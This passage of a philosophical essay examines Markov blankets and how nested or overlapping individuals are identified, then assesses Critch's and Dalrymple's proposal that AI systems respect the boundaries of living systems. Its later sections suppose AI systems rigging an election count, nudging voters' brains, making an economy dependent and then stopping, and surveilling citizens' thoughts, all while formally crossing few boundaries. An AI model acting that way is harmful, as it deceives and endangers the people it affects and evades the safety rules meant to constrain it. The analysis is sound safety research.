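For premise 3, Ramstead and colleagues point to a simulation of eight cells that assemble into a larger shape. Every cell has the same model of what it would sense and signal at each place in the shape. The free energy of the whole group falls as the cells move to their places. This result depends on a shared model that already contains the target shape, and members of two different groups may have no such model in common.

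Ramstead and colleagues treat free energy as additive, so a system's total is the sum over its parts. If a person belongs to both a family and a firm, adding the two groups' totals counts that person twice. The groups may also expect different things of the person. Suppose the family's model gives a probability of 0.9 to the person being at home at seven o'clock, and the firm's model gives 0.1. If the person is at home, the surprise is 0.15 bits for the family and 3.32 bits for the firm. If the person is still at work, the two values swap. The sum is 3.47 bits either way, so minimising it does not predict where the person will be.

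A pluralist can reply that both groups exist and that we should study them separately. This is consistent, but it requires a test of existence that does not depend on the researcher. Ramstead and colleagues want living systems to "carve out their own boundaries". Without such a test, accepting their view means accepting every boundary that any model allows.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

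Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this literature confuses Pearl blankets with Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a statistical tool for "inference with a model", which scientists use to identify the variables that make the others in the model uninformative. A Friston blanket would be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Research on Friston blankets concerns "inference within a model", where the system itself draws inferences from behind its boundary.

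Their objection to drawing boundaries in nature from the mathematics comes down to this:

1. Every set of variables in a graphical model has a Pearl blanket.
2. The modeller chooses the variables, and the blanket depends on that choice.
3. A Pearl blanket therefore does not show where a physical system ends.
4. To turn it into a Friston blanket, we need further philosophical premises, such as that the model's variables and links correspond to real parts and influences. The success of the mathematics does not supply them.

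The placenta illustrates the second step. In the table above, it is a single variable that belongs to the blankets of both mother and foetus. If we instead represent it as two variables, its foetal side and its maternal side, linked in a chain between foetus and mother, then the foetal side is the foetus's blanket and the maternal side is part of the mother's, so the two blankets no longer overlap. Whether mother and foetus have a "shared Markov blanket" depends on how finely we describe the tissue between them.

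Whether an event counts as an action or an outside cause also depends on which system we are considering. When the mother eats, she is acting, but for the foetus her eating is an external event. One response is to look for the boundary in an agent's own model of the world. Rats, for example, distinguish a sound that signals food from the same sound when they have caused it by pressing a lever. They seem to represent their own actions as coming from outside the system they are learning about. That boundary helps explain what the rat learns, but it need not coincide with the rat's skin.

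In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston points out that the literature on the free energy principle often uses phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". Such cautious wording answers the complaint that cells do not literally make inferences, but it does less to answer Bruineberg and colleagues, because a system that only behaves as if it were inferring still needs a boundary. Elsewhere, Friston has described blankets as necessary in any universe that contains distinct things, which is a claim about the world and not just about models.

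If the critics are right, a calculation cannot settle whose organ the placenta is. We would have to appeal to biology, and biological criteria can conflict. Most of the placenta grows from the embryo's cells, which suggests it belongs to the foetus, but neither mother nor child keeps it after birth.

### Keeping only the maximum

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, has a rule for choosing among overlapping systems. It assigns every set of interacting elements a number, φ (phi). Roughly, we divide the set where this does the least damage and measure how much of its influence over its own past and future states is lost. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest φ among those that overlap exists as a conscious whole. The same rule selects one level of detail and one timescale.

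Each experience seems to have definite contents and to unfold at a definite speed, so Tononi and his colleagues conclude that its physical basis must be equally definite. Without exclusion, a brain might contain a vast number of slightly different minds, some differing by only one neuron. Choosing the maximum avoids this without an arbitrary cut-off.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that φ is 5 for the person, 3 for the family and 2 for the firm. Under the rule, the person is a conscious whole and neither group is. The brains of a mother and her foetus do not overlap, so both could be conscious, but the rule would exclude the pair as a third mind if either brain had a higher φ than the pair.

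If closer communication raises the firm's φ to 6, the firm becomes the maximum, and its employees no longer exist as separate conscious wholes, even if each employee's φ is still 5. If two overlapping sets have φ values of 3.00 and 3.01, a shift of only 0.02 in one of them can change which set exists as a conscious whole.

Finding the maximum is also difficult in practice. Even if we consider only divisions into two parts, a set of nine elements has 255, and a set of thirty has more than 500 million. We would have to repeat the search for every candidate set.

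Exclusion is much harder to justify outside consciousness. The premise about definite experience gives no reason to think that the bacteria in a squid's light organ must belong to either the squid or a marine population, but not both. They can contribute to the squid's camouflage at night and to the population's growth the next day.

### Degrees of individuality

David Krakauer and colleagues drop the demand for a yes or no in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020). For them, an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. It doesn't need a membrane or any other visible boundary. Let S be the present state of a system, E the present state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. They distinguish three forms of individuality:

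- organismal, I(S; S′), the information that the system's present gives about its future;
- colonial, I(S; S′ | E), what the system's present adds once we know the environment;
- driven, I(E; S′ | S), what the environment adds once we know the system.

The organismal and driven measures add up to the total information that S and E together provide about S′. The organismal measure minus the colonial one is the net redundancy of system and environment, the same quantity that caused problems when we joined two systems. A whirlwind is close to the driven extreme because it collapses without the right surroundings.

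We can apply the measures to a simple version of the squid. Suppose the light organ glows only if the squid supplies it with oxygen and the bacteria are dense. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. If we take the glow as the only feature of the next state, the measures have the following values in bits.

| System | Organismal | Colonial | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squid | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
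| Bacteria | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

Together, the squid and bacteria provide 0.19 bits more information about the glow than the 0.62 bits they provide when measured separately and added up. This difference is the amount by which synergy exceeds redundancy. It makes precise the common argument that the pair is an individual because it can do something neither partner can do alone. But the same argument applies to two strangers carrying a sofa, so a joint ability is at best evidence of a weak and temporary individual.

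The values change during the day. After the squid expels most of its bacteria, the organ is certain to stay dark, and every number in the table falls to zero. We could conclude that the joint individual disappears each morning. If we measured over whole days, it would persist, because each evening's colony grows from the few bacteria that remained at dawn.

The squid, the pair and the marine population can each have a score, so their overlap causes no contradiction. However, adding variables to a system can never reduce I(S; S′), so the whole world always scores at least as high as any part of it. Selecting a boundary therefore requires a correction for size or some other rule for comparing candidates. This approach also means that "Is this an individual?" may have no answer beyond a set of scores.

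### An innermost blanket

Candidate boundaries also nest and overlap within a single brain. In *The inner screen model of consciousness*, Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2023) describe the brain as a hierarchy of blankets, from parts of neurons up to networks that span the whole brain, and ask which of them carries conscious experience.

They propose that its interior must be irreducible, meaning it contains no further blanket. Its active states must also be able to change how other parts of the brain influence one another. They suggest that these states are brainstem cells that release neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how strongly other neurons respond. The interior controls attention through these cells. We can attend to our breathing but not usually to our heartbeat, which they think explains why we normally experience only the breathing.

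The claim is that every conscious system has at least one "innermost screen", which allows for more than one. On the chain, the interior {x4, x5, x6} is reducible because x5 screens x4 from x6. The interiors {x4, x5} and {x5, x6} are both irreducible, because each contains only two linked variables, with none between them to form a blanket. These two interiors overlap at x5.

Ramstead and colleagues also require the interior to be complex enough to direct behaviour, which rules out pairs as small as these. But larger groups can overlap in the same way if the members of each group are all directly linked to one another. Irreducibility also depends on the scale of description, because a neuron treated as one variable has parts with their own blankets.

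Ramstead and colleagues consider the objection that, if the innermost blanket is what matters, the conscious being might be a small system inside the brain, a kind of homunculus, rather than the person. They answer that the innermost blanket is part of what consciousness is, while the surrounding blankets make that inner system possible. This explains why a person needs the outer blankets, but not fully why the experience belongs to the person.

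Late in pregnancy, the mother would have an innermost blanket, and perhaps the foetus would too. "At least one" allows a system with two, so the model leaves open whether the pair is a further conscious system. Integrated information theory would rule that out if either brain had a higher φ than the pair. The inner screen model's central condition is also hard to check. Ramstead and colleagues hold that nobody outside an intact blanket can observe the states behind it, so an observer would have to infer from other evidence that the interior is irreducible.

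### Blankets around processes

These accounts all start with candidate systems and then select the ones that count. In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson start instead with the processes that keep an organism going. Membranes, enzymes and other structures decay at different speeds, and a living system has to keep rebuilding them. They argue that describing a system by its statistical steady state cannot show whether it produces its own boundary, because pendulums, power grids and candles may all have such a state. They use blankets only as modelling tools, after working out how the processes depend on one another.

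Once we know the processes, we can draw partly overlapping blankets around them instead of one blanket around the organism. In the pregnancy chain, we might assign {x1, x2} to foetal growth, with blanket {x3}; {x2, x3, x4} to nutrient transfer, with blanket {x1, x5}; and {x4, x5, x6} to the mother's metabolism, with blanket {x3, x7}. The variable x2 takes part in both growth and transfer, and x4 in both transfer and the mother's metabolism. We can then say which process the placenta serves, so we no longer have to assign it to one body.

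This flexibility makes it harder to count organisms. A list of processes does not show how many individuals there are, and Bruineberg and colleagues' objection to chosen variables also applies to chosen processes.

Dependence between processes can still provide evidence that the diagram does not. If nutrient transfer stops, the foetus stops growing, but the mother's metabolism can continue. This mainly one-way dependence fits neither two equally independent organisms nor a single organism whose parts all need one another. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore call for evidence from interventions, which can show what a process needs even when several blankets screen it equally well.

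## Respecting boundaries at several scales

Some AI safety researchers propose that an AI system would be safer if it could not violate the boundaries of people and other living systems. This proposal faces the problem from the previous section, because boundaries nest and overlap, and screening alone doesn't settle which ones count.

### The proposal and its proponents

Critch began his series on the subject in July 2022 with *«Boundaries», Part 1*. He describes a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, and gives six examples:

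- a cell membrane;
- a person's skin;
- the fence around a family's yard;
- a firewall around a local computer network;
- a lasting separation between two social groups;
- a national border.

Critch first applied the idea to bargaining. Standard theories of how two parties divide the gains from a deal depend on what each would get if the talks failed. That fallback is often uncertain, because a threat or other event in the talks can affect it. A protected home makes the fallback more secure, since either party can walk away and live there undisturbed. Critch would look for such protection first in a physical boundary, then in a social convention, and finally in what the parties would have agreed before knowing their own positions. He also treats human extinction through AI as a question of whether the boundaries of bodies, minds, territories and cyberspace will hold.

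*«Boundaries», Part 3a* speculates that rules for respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies. Its reason is that parties can more easily agree on preferences they can express in widely shared concepts, such as mutual information and causation.

David Dalrymple (davidad) made boundaries part of a plan for safe AI. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he would confine a superintelligent system and use only plans that verifiably meet safety criteria, such as not violating humans' natural boundaries. He considered this goal much less ambitious than teaching a machine human values. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin and davidad (2024) agree that the boundaries in question are mainly those of humans, and to some degree those of animals, plants, nations and institutions. Dalrymple wants to formalise prohibitions on harming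 people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He accepts that boundaries will not be enough and that clean air and water, for example, need separate requirements.

At the time, Dalrymple was directing Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that he cancelled a planned investment in specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than he had expected. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that he then handed the programme over to Nora Ammann. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out a new plan to build tools with which AI agents can prove that software and other systems work correctly, starting with cybersecurity. One of her examples of a safety requirement is an upper limit on the probability of harm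 compared with doing nothing. The plan does not use boundaries in Critch's sense.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million, including £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, and lists Dalrymple as technical adviser. According to the Center for Humane Technology, he started his own alignment initiative in April 2026. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad discuss his growing hope that some language models already have roughly the right values, although he still puts the risk at 5 to 8 per cent and calls that unacceptable.

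### The rule in exact terms

Critch's measures suggest a single formula for the proposal, although Critch and Dalrymple don't give one. We choose a list of protected systems and set a limit for each. The AI system may carry out a plan only if the unauthorised crossing that the plan causes stays below the limit for every system on the list.

Critch's infiltration is not quite the right measure of crossing. It doesn't separate the AI system's influence from that of the rest of the environment, and it misses influences that never vary, such as a break-in at the same house every night without exception. We can solve both problems by imagining a fair coin flip U that decides whether the AI system carries out the plan or does nothing. As before, V is a system's interior, A and P are the active and passive parts of its boundary, E is its environment, and a prime marks the next moment. Then

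inward crossing = I(V′, A′; U | V, A, P).

This is what the system's next interior and actions reveal about the coin flip, beyond what its present state reveals. It lies between 0 and 1 bit, and a certain break-in scores 1. For the outward direction, let R′ be the AI system's next memory:

outward crossing = I(R′; V | A, P, E).

This is what the AI system learns about the interior by a route other than the system's own actions.

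However, bits don't measure harm. A haircut that visibly changes a person has an inward crossing of 1 bit, while a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing that person has an inward crossing of only 0.0005 bits. A limit strict enough to exclude that plan would forbid almost all contact. We would need different limits for different kinds of crossing, and those limits would have to come from a theory of harm.

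The rule also restricts only what the AI system itself does. Dalrymple's phrase "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" suggests a further duty to stop others from crossing them. This difference largely determines whether we can apply the rule at several scales at once. An AI system that does nothing causes no inward crossing, by definition, and if it also stops observing, it causes no outward crossing. It can therefore comply for every cell, person and state at once. An AI system with a duty to defend may be unable to do so, because protecting one system may require crossing the boundary of another.

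Dalrymple's plan depends on the hypothesis that we can feasibly keep some set of measurable features near zero, and that doing so would make an existential catastrophe unlikely. A restriction on the AI system's own plans is feasible but may not prevent catastrophe. A duty to defend everyone could prevent more but may be impossible to fulfil.

### Protecting the parts and protecting the whole

Protecting every part does not always protect the whole. Suppose an AI system changes an election result while the count is on its way from the polling stations to the capital. The voters learn the false result from the news, which is a legitimate input, so the inward crossing is zero for each of them. For the state it can be as high as 1 bit, because the count is part of the state's interior but lies outside every member, like the word that a passing lorry distorted in an earlier example.

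Small permitted crossings can also add up. Suppose 500,300 people intend to vote for candidate A and 499,700 for candidate B. An AI system tampers with the brains of A's supporters, giving each a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching to B. The inward crossing is 0.0005 bits for each supporter. About 500 of them switch, and B wins by about 400 votes. The election result alone carries almost one full bit of information about whether the AI system carried out its plan.

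A commenter on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gives a more drastic example. An AI system automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops. Everyone dies, although the system has crossed nobody's boundary. The rule does not prohibit this at any scale, because stopping counts as doing nothing. A reply suggests that breaking a promise to support people would be a form of theft, and so a violation. That covers only cases where there was an agreement, and we cannot tell from a Markov blanket whether there was one.

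In Critch's theory, a system's survival depends on both its own decisions and a "sufficiently hospitable" environment, which he links to the idea of a niche. But a limit on boundary crossings doesn't oblige anyone to keep the niche hospitable, so Dalrymple needs separate requirements for air and water.

Protecting the whole does not protect the parts. A state can have secure borders and still abuse its citizens. If its police use implants to read one random private bit from every citizen each day, the exfiltration from each citizen is 1 bit per day, even though nothing crosses the national border.

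The state's border does not protect the citizen from the police. As in any nested system, the rest of the state is outside the citizen, so the police are part of the citizen's surroundings. If the AI system works for the government, everything it does within the country is internal to the state, so the border does not restrict that either.

### Four conflicts

Since protection at one scale does not carry over to another, we might give every scale its own limits. The table shows the results in four cases.

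| Case | Crossing if someone acts | Crossing if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon removes a tumour with the patient's consent | Patient's skin and many cells | Healthy cells, as the tumour spreads |
| Immune cell kills a tumour cell | Tumour cell's membrane | Healthy cells, as the tumour spreads |
| Foreign power stops a state from abusing its citizens | National border | Citizens' bodies and homes |
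| One neighbour drills into a shared wall | Possibly the other neighbour's home | None |

Dalrymple himself uses the example of a surgeon. He points out that, unless the rule takes consent into account, an overzealous protector would stop the blade from piercing the skin. Even a rule that only restricted the AI system's own actions would prevent it from performing the operation.

An immune cell that kills a tumour cell crosses no boundary of the person, because both cells are inside the body. At the scale of cells, however, it does cross a boundary, because it makes holes in the tumour cell's membrane. An AI system that had to defend every cell would need to stop the immune cell, and also stop the tumour from invading its neighbours. If the system protected only whole persons, it would not have to act against the tumour. Dalrymple accepts something like this in an account quoted in the compilation,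 which says that his plan could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer "takes place inside the Markov Blanket". Letting patients authorise treatment would remove this obstacle.

Critch observes that wars consist almost entirely of boundary violations, threats of them and disputes over where the new borders will be. An intervention against an abusive state usually violates the boundaries of soldiers' bodies as well as a national border. The commenter who described the automated economy also argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical by most standards. The reply was that the theory might have to minimise the net number of violations.

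The shared wall is physically the simplest case, but it shows most clearly how much the definitions matter. The wall is part of both homes' boundaries. Suppose one neighbour flips a fair coin to decide whether to drill a hole in it. The result, in bits, depends on whether we count the wall as active or passive for each neighbour.

| Wall's role for the neighbour who drills | Wall's role for the other neighbour | Exfiltration from the first home | Infiltration into the second home |
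|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 | 1 |
| Active | Passive | 0 | 0 |
| Passive | Active | 1 | 1 |
| Passive | Passive | 1 | 0 |

If the wall is passive for the second neighbour, that neighbour only perceives the hole, so it doesn't count as infiltration. If the wall is active for both, neither can touch it without crossing the other's boundary, which resembles joint ownership. If it is active for only one, that neighbour effectively owns it. Critch assigns each feature to whichever side mainly controls it, but two neighbours can have equal control over a wall, and then the physical facts don't determine whose it is, though a property deed might.

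### Choosing or weighting the protected systems

The simplest remedy is to protect only certain kinds of system, such as persons. The immune system could then kill tumour cells, and a state could not use its intact borders to excuse abusing its citizens. However, the rule would not cover the altered election count, because an AI system that changes the count does not cross any person's boundary.

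It is also not always clear where one person ends and another begins, as the pregnancy example showed. In his dialogue with Vals, Dalrymple calls the idea of non-overlapping individuals an important approximation, but he thinks value and meaning come from the overlap between systems. He also doubts that independent minds would all accept "one human, one vote", because individuals are difficult to identify in general. If he is right, a rule that protects only separate persons leaves out much of what makes them valuable.

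Another option is to protect many kinds of system but give them different weights. In a forum discussion of the proposal, one commenter argued that two friends who work together form a larger being with its own membrane. The same would apply to families, companies and cities. The commenter suggested adding up all possible membranes, with most of the weight on individual humans.

Choosing such weights is difficult because there are so many groups. Thirty people can form more than a billion groups of two or more. If each group had a millionth of a person's weight, the groups together would still outweigh the thirty individuals by about 36 to 1. We could give weight only to groups that act together, but then we would need a test to identify them. A weighted sum would also make it worse to harm someone with many friends than to harm a hermit, since the first harm affects more groups.

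A weighted total also allows trade-offs between systems, so a serious violation of one person can be acceptable if it prevents enough small violations elsewhere. A separate limit for each system rules this out, because no benefit to others can justify exceeding one person's limit. The person who suggested minimising net violations disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. Dalrymple also rejects utilitarianism, and describes optimising any one-dimensional measure of the world as essentially "the root of all evil".

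### Leaving some boundaries to law and custom

In a comment on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad, Miyazono suggests that some boundaries have to be chosen. Property rights and the powers of towns or communities vary greatly with culture and local law, so there may be no single natural boundary to discover. An AI system that followed the boundaries already protected by law would be easier to introduce. Following the law would also settle the case of the shared wall, because the system could look up who owns it.

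Miyazono lists harder questions too:

- When does a foetus or baby get its own boundary?
- Is euthanasia always a violation, if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life?
- How much of a toxin can we expose someone to before it becomes a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide?

Laws do answer such questions, but differently from one country to another and from one century to the next.

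Taking an AI system's boundaries from the law works badly when the law is at fault. If a state's laws allow it to torture prisoners, the system has no basis for treating the torture as a violation. Critch's proposal was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid this problem. He insists that a boundary is more than an arbitrary constraint or social norm, and that it does not depend entirely on the living system's own judgement. But his examples include fences and national borders, whose exact positions depend heavily on convention.

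A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* similarly argues that many existing boundaries are arbitrary or mistaken, and that a good theory must identify which ones to disregard. Law cannot do this by itself, because we would need an independent standard to judge the law. Custom therefore seems more useful for settling details, such as who owns a wall, than for deciding who deserves protection.

### Consent, and whose consent counts

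The last remedy lets a system authorise crossings of its own boundary. Critch illustrates it with two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA without disrupting Bailey's decision rule. If that rule then leads Bailey to open its membrane too, DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. Critch compares this with respect for human autonomy, which the Belmont Report codifies as an ethical principle for research on human subjects.

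Dalrymple calls the general version "boundary protocols". He thinks they would be strictly better than his own approach if they worked, but in 2024 he did not see how to work out the mathematics. One could define a crossing as authorised if the system's decision rule, working normally, selects an action that opens the boundary.

That definition is too broad. Many viruses attach to a receptor on a cell, and the cell then takes them in with its ordinary machinery. The cell's decision rule works normally until the virus is inside. Fraud and addictive products can exploit a person's decisions in much the same way. We could also require the decision rule to keep working afterwards, in line with Critch's view that a living system's decisions should preserve the system. This would exclude a lethal virus, but it would also exclude all euthanasia, however carefully the patient had considered it. And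 it would still allow a fraud that leaves the victim poorer but able to make decisions.

Even a good definition of consent for one system doesn't tell us what to do when systems at different levels disagree. Consider three cases:

- Surgery: the patient agrees, but the tumour cells, following their own decision rules, resist.
- Surveillance: a state authorises an AI system to read a citizen's private thoughts, but the citizen refuses.
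- Rescue: an abused citizen asks a foreign AI system for help, but the state refuses it entry.

| Whose consent counts | Surgery | Surveillance | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger system's | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The smaller system's | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Both are needed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Either is enough | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The person's | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

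Only the last row gives the answers most people would probably want. A person is the larger system in the surgery and the smaller one in the other two cases, so no rule based only on position in the hierarchy can produce this row. We have to decide beforehand that persons have a special status. Consent therefore depends on the choice of protected levels and does not replace it.

People can also disagree with one another. The rescue crosses a border that also shields other citizens, some of whom may want it to stay closed. If every citizen has a veto, one opponent can prevent the rescue, but if the majority decides, the abused citizen may be outvoted.

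### Agents made of agents

To ask a state or a company for consent, we need to know when a group can make a decision of its own. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. He presents the argument as an edited conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and sets three requirements:

- The theory should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. If agents vote and the result is a contract, for instance, the theory has changed from agents to something else.
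- It should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the larger agent gains agency at the expense of its members.
- Its objects should represent intentions, such as beliefs and goals.

Kulveit thinks Cartesian frames come close to what he wants, but suit actions better than beliefs and goals. He likes that active inference represents everything as roughly the same kind of object, beliefs. He also wants a theory in which one level can have goals about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

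Such a theory could describe what goes wrong in a state with secure borders and abused citizens. Kulveit hopes it could even express the idea of a larger agent being kind to its parts. He compares a person who suppresses some of their own motives to an "internal dictatorship", and prefers a mind whose desires can trust the whole. Kindness is a different standard from a limit on boundary crossings, because a state could leave every citizen's boundary intact and still be unkind to them.

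A critical reviewer commenting below the post agrees that we need to know when a group of agents counts as a single agent, but is not fully convinced that hierarchy is the right approach. As a simple test, the reviewer suggests that we can attribute intent to an agent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make its actual choice the single best one.

Suppose two agents can each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and both choose the flip. We can explain either agent's choice with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two results match and the other wins if they differ. A player who believes the opponent would anticipate a definite choice of heads or tails expects to lose by making one. Flipping the coin gives an even chance of winning, so it is the single best choice, and each agent can therefore have intent.

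If two agents each flip a coin to make their choice, the pair cannot have a collective intent. The flips produce an even mixture of the four possible results, and the pair could have produced any one of these without flipping. Whatever the pair's goals, the average of the four scores cannot be higher than the best of them, so flipping both coins is never the single best joint choice. If both agents choose heads, the pair can have a collective intent.

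The example is deliberately simple, and the reviewer would generally develop a theory of single agents first. But it raises a problem for consent that is missing from the table above. Every member of a group can have clear intentions while the group itself has none, and then there may be no collective decision to respect.

An agreed procedure for combining the members' wishes could produce such a decision. Ammann treats this as an open problem for Safeguarded AI, which needs legitimate ways to combine people's preferences about acceptable risks, and she mentions bargaining solutions as one possibility. But to use bargaining solutions to decide which boundaries to protect, we would first need to know what each party could fall back on if they reached no agreement, and Critch wanted boundaries to provide that fallback.
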